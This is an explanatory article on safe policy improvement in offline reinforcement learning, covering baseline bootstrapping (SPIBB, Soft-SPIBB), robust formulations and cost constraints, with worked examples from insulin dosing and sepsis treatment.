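# Safe policy improvement from batch data under cost constraints in reinforcement learning

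## What does it mean to improve a policy safely from fixed data, and what does a cost signal add?

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An organisation has a policy, meaning a way of making a recurring decision, and a record of what it did and what happened next. It wants to learn a better policy from that record alone, without trying anything out, and wants some assurance before switching that the new policy will not do worse than the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) mentions crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may show only after several years and a bad update can do damage all that time. That paper considers a single measure of success, the reward. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija,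 Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends the work to several signals at once, so that a learner can also keep a cost, such as harm to patients, from rising.

### The decision process and the record

One example is insulin dosing after heart surgery. Clinicians adjust the dose through the first day, aiming to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, and too much can push it dangerously low. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) divided the hospital records of 5,228 such patients into hourly steps and trained a dosing program on them.

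The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has these parts:

- states s: here the patient's condition in a given hour, which Desman and colleagues describe by more than 70 features, from past glucose readings to other drugs;
- actions a: the insulin dose for that hour;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a): how likely each next state s′ is after action a in state s;
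- a reward r(s, a): a number that scores the step, for instance 1 for an hour in the target range and 0 otherwise;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. If something in the patient's history matters, the state has to include it.

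A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The clinicians' existing practice is the baseline policy, π_b. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards when someone follows it:

J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it measures how far ahead rewards still matter.

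Two related quantities do most of the work in the algorithms. The value V^π(s) is the return from state s onwards under π. The action-value Q^π(s, a) is the return from taking action a now and following π from the next step on, so that

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), summed over the next states s′.

The advantage of action a in state s is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). Under the clinicians' baseline policy, a dose of four units has a positive advantage for a patient in a given condition if giving it this hour and then following the baseline has a higher expected return than following the baseline from the start.

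In the batch setting, the learner does not interact with patients. It has only the batch data, a fixed set of recorded states, actions, rewards and next states (and costs, if the problem includes them). Laroche and colleagues assume that it also has access to π_b, which is reasonable when the baseline is software, but nobody has written down the clinicians' dosing probabilities. For that case, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimated the baseline from the same records and still proved guarantees relative to the true baseline.

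### Why the estimated model is too optimistic

The obvious way to use the data is to count. If N(s, a) is the number of times action a appears in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number of times s′ came next, the estimated transition probability is

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a),

and the estimated reward is the average of the recorded rewards. These frequencies and averages make up the estimated model, or maximum-likelihood model. What to do about pairs that never occur is a matter of convention. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, disable the action in that state, while Chen and colleagues treat every next state as equally likely. Laroche and colleagues use the name "Basic RL" for the method that then looks for the best policy in the estimated model as though the model were the truth.

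Dividing successes by attempts discards the sample size, so one success in one attempt and 10,000 successes in 10,000 attempts both give an estimate of 100 per cent. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) illustrates the problem with a dataset in which one action appears 10,000 times and every other action once. As an invented example, suppose that in some state the usual dose brings glucose into range 80 per cent of the time, over 10,000 records. Five unusual doses appear once each, and each has a true success rate of 30 per cent. The chance that at least one of the five worked when it was tried is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Whenever that happens, the model estimates that dose's success rate at 100 per cent, and Basic RL switches to it. Averaged over all possible outcomes of the five trials, the expected success rate falls from 80 per cent to about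 38 per cent.

More records of the usual dose would not help. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that the loss can stay constant even when nearly all the data come from the best action, and Chen and colleagues give a compact version of the proof. Two actions have true average rewards of 1 and 0, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The better action appears N − 1 times in the data and the worse one once. The better action's observed average is below 1 with probability one half, and the single draw of the worse action is 1 or above with probability at least 0.15. These events are independent, so a learner that picks the action with the higher average is wrong with probability at least 0.075, whatever N is. The bound is loose, because as N grows the better action's average settles at 1 and the error depends only on the single draw of the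 worse action, which puts the true probability near 0.16.

In a process with many steps, the equation for Q computes the value of the present action from the value of the next state, so one lucky record raises the apparent value of every decision that leads towards it. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the same mechanism in current methods, where the values of weakly represented actions rest on extrapolation and the errors propagate through learning. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) calls the general effect the "optimizer's curse", an older term from the decision analysts Smith and Winkler. Even when each estimate is unbiased, the option that looks best tends to deliver less than its estimate, because it looks best partly through a favourable error.

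Choosing the best of many models may have somewhat inflated the insulin study's results. Desman and colleagues used a training method that lowers the estimated values of rare actions, but they trained 200 models and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on their internal test set. On that set, its estimated return was 0.0, against −1.29 for the clinicians. On records from other hospitals, the gap shrank to −0.63 against −1.02. Different patients and record-keeping could explain much of the drop, so selection is only one possible cause. The model's estimated return was still higher than the clinicians', but both comparisons rely on old records, and Desman and colleagues call for a silent deployment and then a prospective trial before anyone relies on the model.

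### The formal criterion

A high predicted return, then, is weak evidence that a policy is good. The safe policy improvement (SPI) criterion asks for something else. A learned policy π satisfies it if

P( J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where both returns are returns in the real environment, not in the estimated model.

The margin ζ sets how much worse than the baseline the new policy may be. It is measured in units of return, so if returns range from 0 to 100, a margin of 1 allows a drop of up to one per cent of that range. The parameter δ sets the allowed probability that the new policy falls short by more than ζ, and the criterion does not limit how large the loss can be when that happens. Making either number smaller requires more data or a policy closer to the baseline.

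An early definition, in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), called a policy safe if it was guaranteed to improve on the baseline. The version with a margin, ζ, is weaker but remains standard. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ζ is slack, so a policy can meet the criterion without improving on the baseline. The baseline itself meets it. The criterion therefore always appears as a constraint on a search for higher return. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), from Laroche and colleagues, searches for higher return while keeping the baseline's behaviour wherever data are too few.

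The meaning of the probability in a safety guarantee depends on what is treated as uncertain. Laroche and colleagues treat the data as fixed and the environment as uncertain. With δ = 0.1, the policy must meet the safety requirement in environments that together have 90 per cent of the probability, given the records. Other methods treat the environment as fixed and the dataset as a random sample, so the procedure may fail on at most one in ten of the datasets that could be drawn. Both guarantees concern the average return, so an individual patient may still fare worse under a policy that is better for patients as a whole.

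### Cost as a second signal

A policy can earn a higher total reward while causing more harm. For example, a policy that doses more aggressively might raise the total by bringing many high readings into range, but also cause more dangerous lows. To track the harm separately, one can record a cost c(s, a) ≥ 0, such as 1 for every hour below 70 mg/dL. The cost return J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of these costs, and lower is better.

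Laroche and colleagues remark that safety is an overloaded term in reinforcement learning. Even within the narrow setting of one reward and one cost, it can stand for three different demands:

| Demand | Condition on the new policy π | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Reward guarantee | J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_b) − ζ | the baseline's return |
| Joint guarantee | J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_b) − ζ and J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_b) + ζ | the baseline's return and cost return |
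| Fixed limit | J_C(π) ≤ τ | a number τ that the user chooses |

With batch data, each condition can be guaranteed only with some probability. Satija and colleagues require all the conditions to hold together with probability above 1 − δ, so δ = 0.1 allows less than a 10 per cent chance of falling short on either signal. They also use the same ζ for every signal, which makes sense only if the signals have comparable scales.

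The fixed limit belongs to a framework with its own literature, the constrained Markov decision process, which Satija and colleagues trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It is a Markov decision process with a cost added, in which the task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ τ.

This definition does not refer to the baseline. The limit applies to an average, so single episodes may exceed it. Satija and colleagues object mainly that the user has to know the right limit in advance. With fixed data, it may also be that no policy meets the limit, or that the data are insufficient to confirm that any does. The two baseline-relative guarantees avoid this problem because the learner can always return the baseline.

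Satija and colleagues' hospital experiment shows that a policy can meet one of these demands and fall far short of another. The experiment used intensive-care records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy decides how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give each patient. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. The cost was 10 for every treatment that clinicians had chosen fewer than ten times for patients in the same state. On held-out records, the clinicians' own policy had a survival return of 64.78 and a cost return of 13.58.

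Optimising survival alone in the estimated model gave a policy with a survival return of 97.68 and a cost return of 27.64. By these estimates, it easily meets the reward guarantee but fails the joint one because it doubles the cost. A guarantee on the weighted sum of the two signals would still be met with equal preference weights λ (the user's weights for combining signals into one objective), because the survival gain of 32.90 outweighs the extra cost of 14.06. The survival estimate is also suspect. It is close to the ceiling of 100 for a group of very ill people, and the policy relies heavily on treatments with few records, where over-optimism would be expected.

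Optimising only the cost had the opposite result, with a cost return of 0.04, low enough for almost any fixed limit, and a survival return of 58.27, below the clinicians'. If the hospital set a cost limit of 10, the clinicians' policy would exceed it with a cost return of 13.58, but a learner that copied that policy would still satisfy both baseline-relative guarantees. If the limit were 20, a policy with a cost return of 18 would meet it but be clearly worse on cost than the clinicians' policy.

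A baseline-relative guarantee is only as good as the baseline. Galesloot and colleagues argue that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe and gives no lower bound on the actual safety of the resulting policy. They reserve the term "safety guarantee" for requirements stated independently of the baseline, and call what SPI provides a performance guarantee. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the joint guarantee. Desman and colleagues cite studies in which between 5 and 21 per cent of heart-surgery patients had an episode of low glucose. A guarantee of "no more episodes than before" would allow a rate about four times as high at a hospital at the top of that range as at one at the bottom.

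## How does baseline bootstrapping keep the new policy from doing worse on reward?

A learner has to compare a new policy with the baseline to judge whether it is safe, but it knows the environment only from limited data. One approach, which predates SPIBB, is to look for a policy that beats the baseline in every environment that is plausible given the data. SPIBB keeps the aim of this robust approach but replaces its difficult optimisation with a simple rule about which of the baseline's action probabilities the learner may change.

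### The robust approach

The approach needs a bound on how wrong the estimated model can be. For each state and action, the error function e(s, a) limits the total difference between the true and the estimated transition probabilities:

Σ | P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a) | ≤ e(s, a), summed over the next states s′.

This difference is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no next state in common. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Marek Petrik, Yinlam Chow and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh derive e from an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. It is a relative of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, give a version that also covers estimated rewards:

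e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

Quadrupling the number of records halves the error. The logarithm comes from requiring the bound to hold for all state-action pairs at once, and the factor 2^|S| comes from counting every subset of next states whose frequency could be off. With 25 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, e is above 2 for any pair with fewer than 13 records, which is too large to be informative. It is about 1 at 50 records and 0.1 at 5,000.

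Nadjahi and colleagues also use a smaller function, e_Q, which has the same form without the factor 2^|S|. It bounds the error in the baseline's action-value, a single number for each state-action pair, rather than the error in a whole distribution. The action-value error is at most e_Q(s, a) · V_max, where V_max is an upper limit on the size of any return. With 50 records in the same example, e_Q is about 0.55.

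The error function defines a set of plausible models, Ξ. It contains every model whose transition probabilities lie within e(s, a) of the estimates and whose rewards lie within e(s, a) · R_max, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true environment is in this set. Writing J_R(π, M) for the return of policy π in model M, Petrik and colleagues look for the policy that achieves

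max over π of min over M in Ξ of [ J_R(π, M) − J_R(π_b, M) ].

The baseline scores zero here, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true environment is in Ξ, that policy does at least as well as the baseline.

Petrik and colleagues proved in 2016 that this problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case of it efficiently would also solve a large family of other hard problems efficiently, and no such method is known. The difficulty arises even when π is fixed and only the worst model remains to be found. Finding the worst model for a single policy is easy, because an opponent who picks the transition probabilities in each state faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In the comparison, however, the opponent needs one set of probabilities that makes π do badly and π_b do well. A choice that hurts π may also hurt the baseline, so solving the problem state by state no longer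 works.

The proof uses this conflict to turn any formula built from true-or-false variables into a decision problem in which the opponent's choices stand for truth values. The difference between the two returns reaches its minimum of −2 only if those choices make the formula true. Finding the worst model therefore determines whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard hard problem.

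An easier alternative is to maximise the worst-case return of π on its own and adopt the result only if its worst case beats the baseline's best case. This is tractable but too cautious, as an example in the same paper shows. The baseline makes a mistake in a state where the consequences are known exactly, and a new policy corrects it. Both policies then pass through the same uncertain state, which is worth either −10 or +10. The corrected policy's return is −9 or 11, and the baseline's is −10 or 10. The correction therefore gains 1 in either case, but the test rejects the new policy because its worst case, −9, is below the baseline's best case, 10.

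As a compromise, Petrik and colleagues proposed assuming that the estimated model has no error for the actions the baseline takes. This makes the baseline's return a known constant and the problem tractable. Over 40 runs on a 36-state model of website customers, this method clearly beat the worst-case method when data were scarce. Laroche and colleagues object that many baselines give every action some probability. The assumption then treats the whole model as error-free, so the method reduces to Basic RL, which trusts the estimated model completely.

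### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues changed the objective in 2019. They maximise the return in the estimated model M̂, on condition that the policy loses no more than ζ to the baseline in any model in Ξ. With enough records of every pair, this would need no new algorithm. It follows from a theorem of Petrik and colleagues that Basic RL meets the condition once every pair has

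N(s, a) ≥ ( 8 V_max² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) ) · log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ).

A single neglected pair breaks this requirement, and Simão and colleagues note that the smallest count is almost always zero even in very small tasks. SPIBB lets pairs fall short of the required count and takes away the learner's freedom to change them. It works as follows:

1. Count the records of each pair and build the estimated model.
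2. Choose a threshold N∧ and put every pair with fewer than N∧ records into a set of uncertain pairs.
3. Start with the baseline as the current policy, and compute its action-values in the estimated model.
4. In each state, give every uncertain action exactly its baseline probability. Add up the baseline probabilities of the other actions and give the whole sum to whichever of them has the highest estimated action-value.
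5. Compute the action-values of the resulting policy and repeat step 4, until the policy stops changing.

The algorithm is policy iteration, a standard way to solve a known Markov decision process, with an added rule about uncertain actions. In a state with no well-sampled action, the learner copies the baseline. Laroche and colleagues prove that the algorithm still converges to the best policy in the estimated model among those that respect the rule. The rule adds negligible computation. In 2026, Galesloot and colleagues still present SPIBB as the practical alternative to the robust formulation.

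If an action's recorded outcomes were lucky, they can still inflate the estimated values of earlier decisions, but only in proportion to the probability that the baseline gives the action, whereas Basic RL would switch to the action entirely.

### One state with three actions

Suppose that a state offers three actions, with the invented numbers below, and that N∧ = 10.

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
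|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Records | 50 | 12 | 2 |
| Estimated action-value | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Greedy learner's probability | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SPIBB's probability | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A greedy learner always takes the third action, based on two records. SPIBB leaves that action's probability at 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to the second action, because its estimated value of 1.4 is higher than the first action's 1.0.

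The third action contributes the same amount to the new policy as to the baseline, so its value cancels out of the comparison. If later behaviour stays the same, SPIBB's gain in this state is 0.8 × 1.4 − (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.4) = 0.20, whatever the third action is worth. If its true value is 0.2, the baseline earns 0.96 on average, SPIBB earns 1.16 and the greedy learner earns 0.2. The worst-case test failed because it lacked this cancellation. The gain does depend on the estimates for the first two actions, and the estimate for the second is based on only 12 records.

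Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it. In each state, it goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. An uncertain action gets its baseline probability, or whatever probability is left if that is less, and the first well-sampled action gets all the remaining probability. With the numbers in the table, this again gives probabilities of 0, 0.8 and 0.2.

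If the third action's estimated value is 0.2 instead of 3.0, SPIBB still gives the three actions probabilities of 0, 0.8 and 0.2, so it keeps taking an action that looks bad. The variant gives 0, 1 and 0. This policy has a higher estimated value, but the evidence against the third action is still only two records. If that action's true value is 3.0, the baseline earns 1.52 on average and the variant 1.4, so dropping the action has made the policy worse. The safety proof therefore does not cover the variant, and *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich et al., 2022) classes it as a heuristic.

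### The safety theorem

For SPIBB itself, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy π satisfies J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_b) − ζ, where

ζ = ( 4 V_max / (1 − γ) ) · √( (2 / N∧) · log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ J_R(π, M̂) − J_R(π_b, M̂) ].

The square root, written e∧ below, is the error function for a pair with exactly N∧ records. The term in square brackets is the improvement the estimated model predicts. It cannot be negative, because the learner can choose the baseline itself.

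The user sets N∧ and δ, and the theorem then gives ζ. If the predicted improvement is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real gain. Raising N∧ shrinks the first term but lets the learner change fewer probabilities, which limits the predicted improvement. At the thresholds used in experiments, the first term is far larger than any possible return, so the experiments test the algorithm rather than the bound.

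The proof has to deal with an awkward fact. Uncertain actions remain in the policy, and the estimates of their consequences may be very poor. Laroche and colleagues get round this by regrouping the steps. The learner's only real decisions are choices among well-sampled actions. After such a choice, the process may pass through several steps in which an uncertain action is taken with its baseline probability, before the learner next has a say. In the three-action state, for example, the learner decides with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 the third action follows automatically. The proof treats each choice, together with everything up to the next one, as a single long step. (The technical name for a process with such steps is a semi-Markov decision process.)

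The baseline generated the data, so every record of a well-sampled action comes with an example of what the baseline did next. Each long step therefore has at least N∧ examples, however rare the actions inside it are, and its estimation error is at most e∧. A lemma then shows that for any policy that respects the rule, the return in the estimated model is within 2 e∧ V_max / (1 − γ) of the true return. The proof applies this to both policies:

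J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π, M̂) − 2 e∧ V_max / (1 − γ)

J_R(π_b) ≤ J_R(π_b, M̂) + 2 e∧ V_max / (1 − γ)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the theorem. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the lemma holds with half this error, but they have not proved it.

The error bound applies to long steps counted directly in the data, but the estimated model builds them by chaining single-step estimates, some of which rest on one or two records. The paper does not explain why the same bound covers both. The meaning of the probability 1 − δ is also somewhat unclear, because Laroche and colleagues describe their guarantee as one about uncertain environments given fixed data, whereas Weissman's inequality concerns random data from a fixed environment. It is easier to defend 1 − δ as the share of possible datasets on which the procedure succeeds.

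Later work tightened the theorem without changing the algorithm. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, treat a transition with many possible next states as a chain of transitions with two outcomes each. This replaces 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| inside the logarithm with 8 |S|² |A|², which is much smaller unless there are very few states. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) presents a different algorithm, with a bound that depends on the number of state-action pairs seen at least N∧ times rather than on the total number of states and actions.

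### Gridworld and random-model experiments

Laroche and colleagues first tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid. The learner starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 on reaching the opposite corner. A move goes in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time, in the opposite direction 5 per cent, and to each side 10 per cent. With γ = 0.95, the baseline has a return of 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The datasets contained between 10 and 10,000 trajectories, each a complete run from start to goal. For each size, they generated a dataset, trained a policy with each method and measured its return, and repeated this 100,000 times. They reported the average return over all repetitions and over the worst 1 per cent.

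Basic RL beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, at times even from very large datasets, where a few state-action pairs still had only one or two records. The variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1 per cent of runs. Standard SPIBB did slightly worse, falling a little below the baseline with a low threshold and only 10 trajectories per dataset. With the threshold N∧ set to 20, both were safe and came close to the optimum on large datasets.

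The closest competitor on average return was the reward-adjusted method, RaMDP, which subtracts a penalty of κ/√N(s, a) from each estimated reward. Scholl and colleagues divide the field into methods that lower the value of uncertain actions, as RaMDP does, and methods that restrict which policies the learner may choose, as SPIBB does. In the gridworld, RaMDP matched the variant's average at κ = 0.003 but had some disastrous runs on small datasets. At 0.002 it behaved like Basic RL, and at 0.004 it avoided the goal. According to the theory behind the method, κ should be about 100 for this task.

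The worst-case method did worse than Basic RL. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful and the reward was reliably zero, and it ignored the goal. These results leave out the method's safety test. With the test on, the method returned the baseline for every dataset of fewer than 50,000 trajectories.

One small grid could favour a particular method, so Laroche and colleagues also generated environments at random. Each had 50 states (the appendix says 25) and four actions, and each action could lead to four next states. The only reward was 1 for reaching a goal, which they placed in the state hardest to reach. They also varied the baseline's quality from 10 to 90 per cent of the way between a uniformly random policy and the optimal one.

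With the weakest baselines, almost any change was an improvement. Basic RL and RaMDP did best, on average and in their worst runs, and SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets. With the strongest baselines, the SPIBB variant had the highest average, followed by RaMDP, standard SPIBB and Basic RL. In the worst 1 per cent of runs, only the two SPIBB algorithms counted as safe.

"Safe" here allows a small loss. Scores are normalised so that the baseline gets 0 and the optimal policy gets 1, and Laroche and colleagues still consider −0.5 a good result. The optimal return averaged about 0.6, so the strongest baselines were at most about 0.06 below the optimum. For them, a score of −0.5 means losing at most about 0.03 in return.

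Another gridworld experiment helps explain why the variant does so well despite lacking a proof. The researchers collected the data with a uniformly random policy but still compared performance against the old baseline, which breaks an assumption of the theorem. Both algorithms still outperformed their competitors, though they were not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 trajectories. Standard SPIBB was slightly ahead of the variant in this experiment. Laroche and colleagues explain that a sensible baseline tends to take better-than-average actions, so an action with few records is more often a poor one and dropping it usually helps. In data from a random policy, an action's rarity does not indicate that it is poor.

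These results are good evidence that the rule prevents the worst failures of Basic RL in small environments, but weaker evidence that a user could pick the right threshold, N∧. The researchers could compare many thresholds because they could measure every policy's true return, which an organisation with only a fixed dataset cannot do. However, safety held over a wide range of thresholds, so the choice may not need to be precise.

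Wienhöft and colleagues repeated the gridworld experiment 1,000 times for each dataset size and added two other environments, one of them with 376 states. Basic RL's worst runs fell well below the baseline in all three environments. Their tighter bound justifies a lower threshold for the same ζ, which let SPIBB start improving on the gridworld baseline with about half as much data. They still had to set the initial threshold by hand.

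Engelen and colleagues showed in 2025 that pooling records can free more pairs without lowering the threshold, when the user knows that several pairs share the same transition probabilities. On an icy grid, for instance, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square. An action with two records on one square may then have hundreds in total, so SPIBB no longer has to copy the baseline there. The original safety proof still applies if the pairs actually share these probabilities.

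### When the baseline itself is unknown

Where nobody has written down the baseline's probabilities, as with the clinicians' dosing, Simão and colleagues estimate them by counting:

π̂_b(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s),

where N(s) is the number of records that start in state s. In states without records, they give every action the same probability. SPIBB then runs as before, with π̂_b in place of π_b.

The counts in the three-action example, 50, 12 and 2, would give an estimated baseline of 0.78, 0.19 and 0.03, instead of the true 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Samples of 64 decisions from the true baseline would almost never be so lopsided. SPIBB would hold the third action at 0.03 and give 0.97 to the second. The uncertain action no longer cancels out of the comparison with the true baseline, because the new policy takes it with probability 0.03 and the true baseline takes it with probability 0.2.

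Simão and colleagues account for this with an extra term. With probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′, the new policy loses no more to the true baseline than

ζ + ( 2 R_max / (1 − γ) ) · √( ( 3 |S| |A| + 4 log(1/δ′) ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of trajectories and δ′ is the allowed probability of error in each of two extra steps. No setting of the algorithm removes the added term. Simão and colleagues point out that otherwise one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and obtain a guarantee of doing as well as that policy. The term depends on the number of trajectories because the steps within a trajectory influence one another. A few very long hospital stays may supply many records but still say little about how often patients reach each state.

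The proof first compares the new policy with the estimated baseline, using the SPIBB theorem, and then compares the estimated baseline with the true one. The second step compares the states and actions each baseline visits with those in the dataset, which bounds how far the two baselines' visits can differ.

Both parts contain an informal step. In the first, Simão and colleagues apply the theorem as though the estimated baseline had produced the data, because the data are more likely under it than under the true baseline. In the second, they argue that the estimated baseline should be closer to the dataset it came from than to an independent one, so a bound for independent data should still hold. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't prove it separately.

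Simão and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 50 states and a strong baseline, using N∧ = 7 and 250,000 random repetitions. On small datasets, the estimated baseline was slightly worse than the true one on average, and much worse at the 1 per cent quantile, the level that 99 per cent of runs exceed. SPIBB did slightly better on average with the estimated baseline than with the true one. They suggest that errors in the estimate can help because the learner benefits when the estimate happens to favour a good action, and can often plan a route that avoids the state when it favours a bad one.

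Not knowing the true baseline lowered SPIBB's 1 per cent quantile on the smallest datasets, where it was close to that of the estimated baseline. From around 100 trajectories, SPIBB with an estimated baseline had a 1 per cent quantile close to that of standard SPIBB, which uses the true baseline. In the same experiment, Basic RL and RaMDP had fairly high averages but often returned policies much worse than the estimated baseline.

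## Can rarely tried actions be changed a little, and does the proof hold?

With a threshold of 10, SPIBB freezes the probability of an action that has nine records but lets the learner freely change the probability of an action that has ten. In 2019, Nadjahi and colleagues replaced the threshold with a budget in a method called Soft-SPIBB. The learner may change the probability of any recorded action, but changes to rarely seen actions use up the budget faster. Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB in their experiments. They also published a proof of its safety, but Scholl and colleagues showed in 2022 that the proof does not hold.

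### A budget for each state

In every state s, the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) · | π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) | ≤ ε, summed over the actions a.

Each transfer of probability counts twice toward the budget ε, once for the action that loses probability and once for the action that gains it. With ε = 0 the learner has to copy the baseline, and with a very large ε the method becomes Basic RL. SPIBB is the special case where every state-action pair below the threshold has an infinite error and every other pair has an error of ε/2. The probability changes in a state add up to at most 2, so changes to pairs with an error of ε/2 can never exceed the budget.

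Take the three-action state again, with baseline probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and estimated action-values of 1.0, 1.4 and 3.0. Suppose that the errors are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 and that ε = 0.1. (These errors have the right proportions for 50, 12 and 2 records, but in an environment with 25 states the formula for e_Q would make them nearly three times as large.) The learner could spend the whole budget on any of these transfers:

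| Transfer | Cost per unit of probability | Probability moved | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action to second | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.067 |
| First action to third | 1.2 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Second action to third | 1.4 | 0.071 | 0.114 |

The best choice is to move about 0.083 from the first action to the third, which gives probabilities of 0.417, 0.3 and 0.283.

Soft-SPIBB's gain in this state, unlike SPIBB's, depends on the third action's true value. If that value is 0.2, the transfer lowers the average from 0.96 to about 0.89. The budget therefore allows harmful changes but limits their size. If every action-value estimate is within e_Q(s, a) · V_max of its true value, the learner misjudges the effect of its changes in one state by at most ε · V_max.

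Like SPIBB, Soft-SPIBB uses policy iteration, but each improvement step must solve a small constrained problem in every state. The exact algorithm solves it as a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints, using the simplex method. The approximate algorithm moves probability from the action with the lowest estimated value to the action with the largest gain in value per unit of error. It then subtracts the error this adds from the error budget and goes on to the next-lowest action.

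*Soft Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2018), an earlier workshop paper, gives pseudo-code for this procedure in which neither action in a transfer may use more than half of the remaining budget. In the three-action state, the procedure moves 0.05 from the first action to the third and then 0.02 from the second to the third. The estimated gain is 0.132 instead of 0.167, and a little of the budget is left over, but the algorithm is fast. In a timing test on the gridworld, it ran faster than SPIBB and took about twice as long as Basic RL.

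### The reported gains

The main experiment used random environments with 50 states, as in the SPIBB experiments, but Nadjahi and colleagues added a second, easier-to-reach goal after constructing the baseline. With the strongest baselines and ε = 2, the approximate algorithm beat both SPIBB algorithms, on average and in the worst 1 per cent of runs. Basic RL and RaMDP, the method that penalises rewards, had higher averages but were unsafe. In its worst 0.1 per cent of runs, the approximate algorithm fell slightly below the baseline only when the baseline was at its strongest and the dataset had fewer than 20 trajectories. The exact algorithm was slightly better on average but slightly less safe, so its results did not justify the extra computation.

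The added goal favours Soft-SPIBB. The baseline was not designed to reach it, so good actions could easily be rare in the data, and Nadjahi and colleagues say they added it to show that their method is less conservative. The 2018 gridworld experiment had no added goal, and its baseline came from the optimal policy. With a budget of 4, the soft algorithms did best on small datasets, but SPIBB overtook their plain versions on larger ones because the actions that the baseline rarely took were bad. With a budget of 10, the soft algorithms were no longer safe.

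### A theorem for one step and a theorem for many

Nadjahi and colleagues offer two safety theorems. The simpler one uses e_Q, the bound on errors in the baseline's action-values. Write Q_b(s, a) for the true action-value under the baseline and Q̂_b(s, a) for its estimate. The theorem has two conditions, which must hold in every state:

- the policy stays within the budget, with e_Q as the error function;
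- the policy is advantageous over the baseline in the estimated model, meaning that Σ Q̂_b(s, a) · [ π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) ] ≥ 0, summed over the actions.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_R(π) ≥ J_R(π_b) − ε V_max / (1 − γ).

The proof starts from an exact formula for the difference between two policies:

J_R(π) − J_R(π_b) = Σ d(s) Σ Q_b(s, a) · [ π(a | s) − π_b(a | s) ],

where d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s under the new policy. Now split Q_b into its estimate and the estimation error. The part with the estimate cannot be negative, because the policy is advantageous. The part with the error costs at most ε V_max per visit, because of the budget, and the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ).

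With γ = 0.95, the permitted loss is 20 ε V_max, where ε is the budget. No two returns can differ by more than 2 V_max, so the theorem gives no guarantee for budgets of 0.1 or more, including the budget of 2 used in the experiments.

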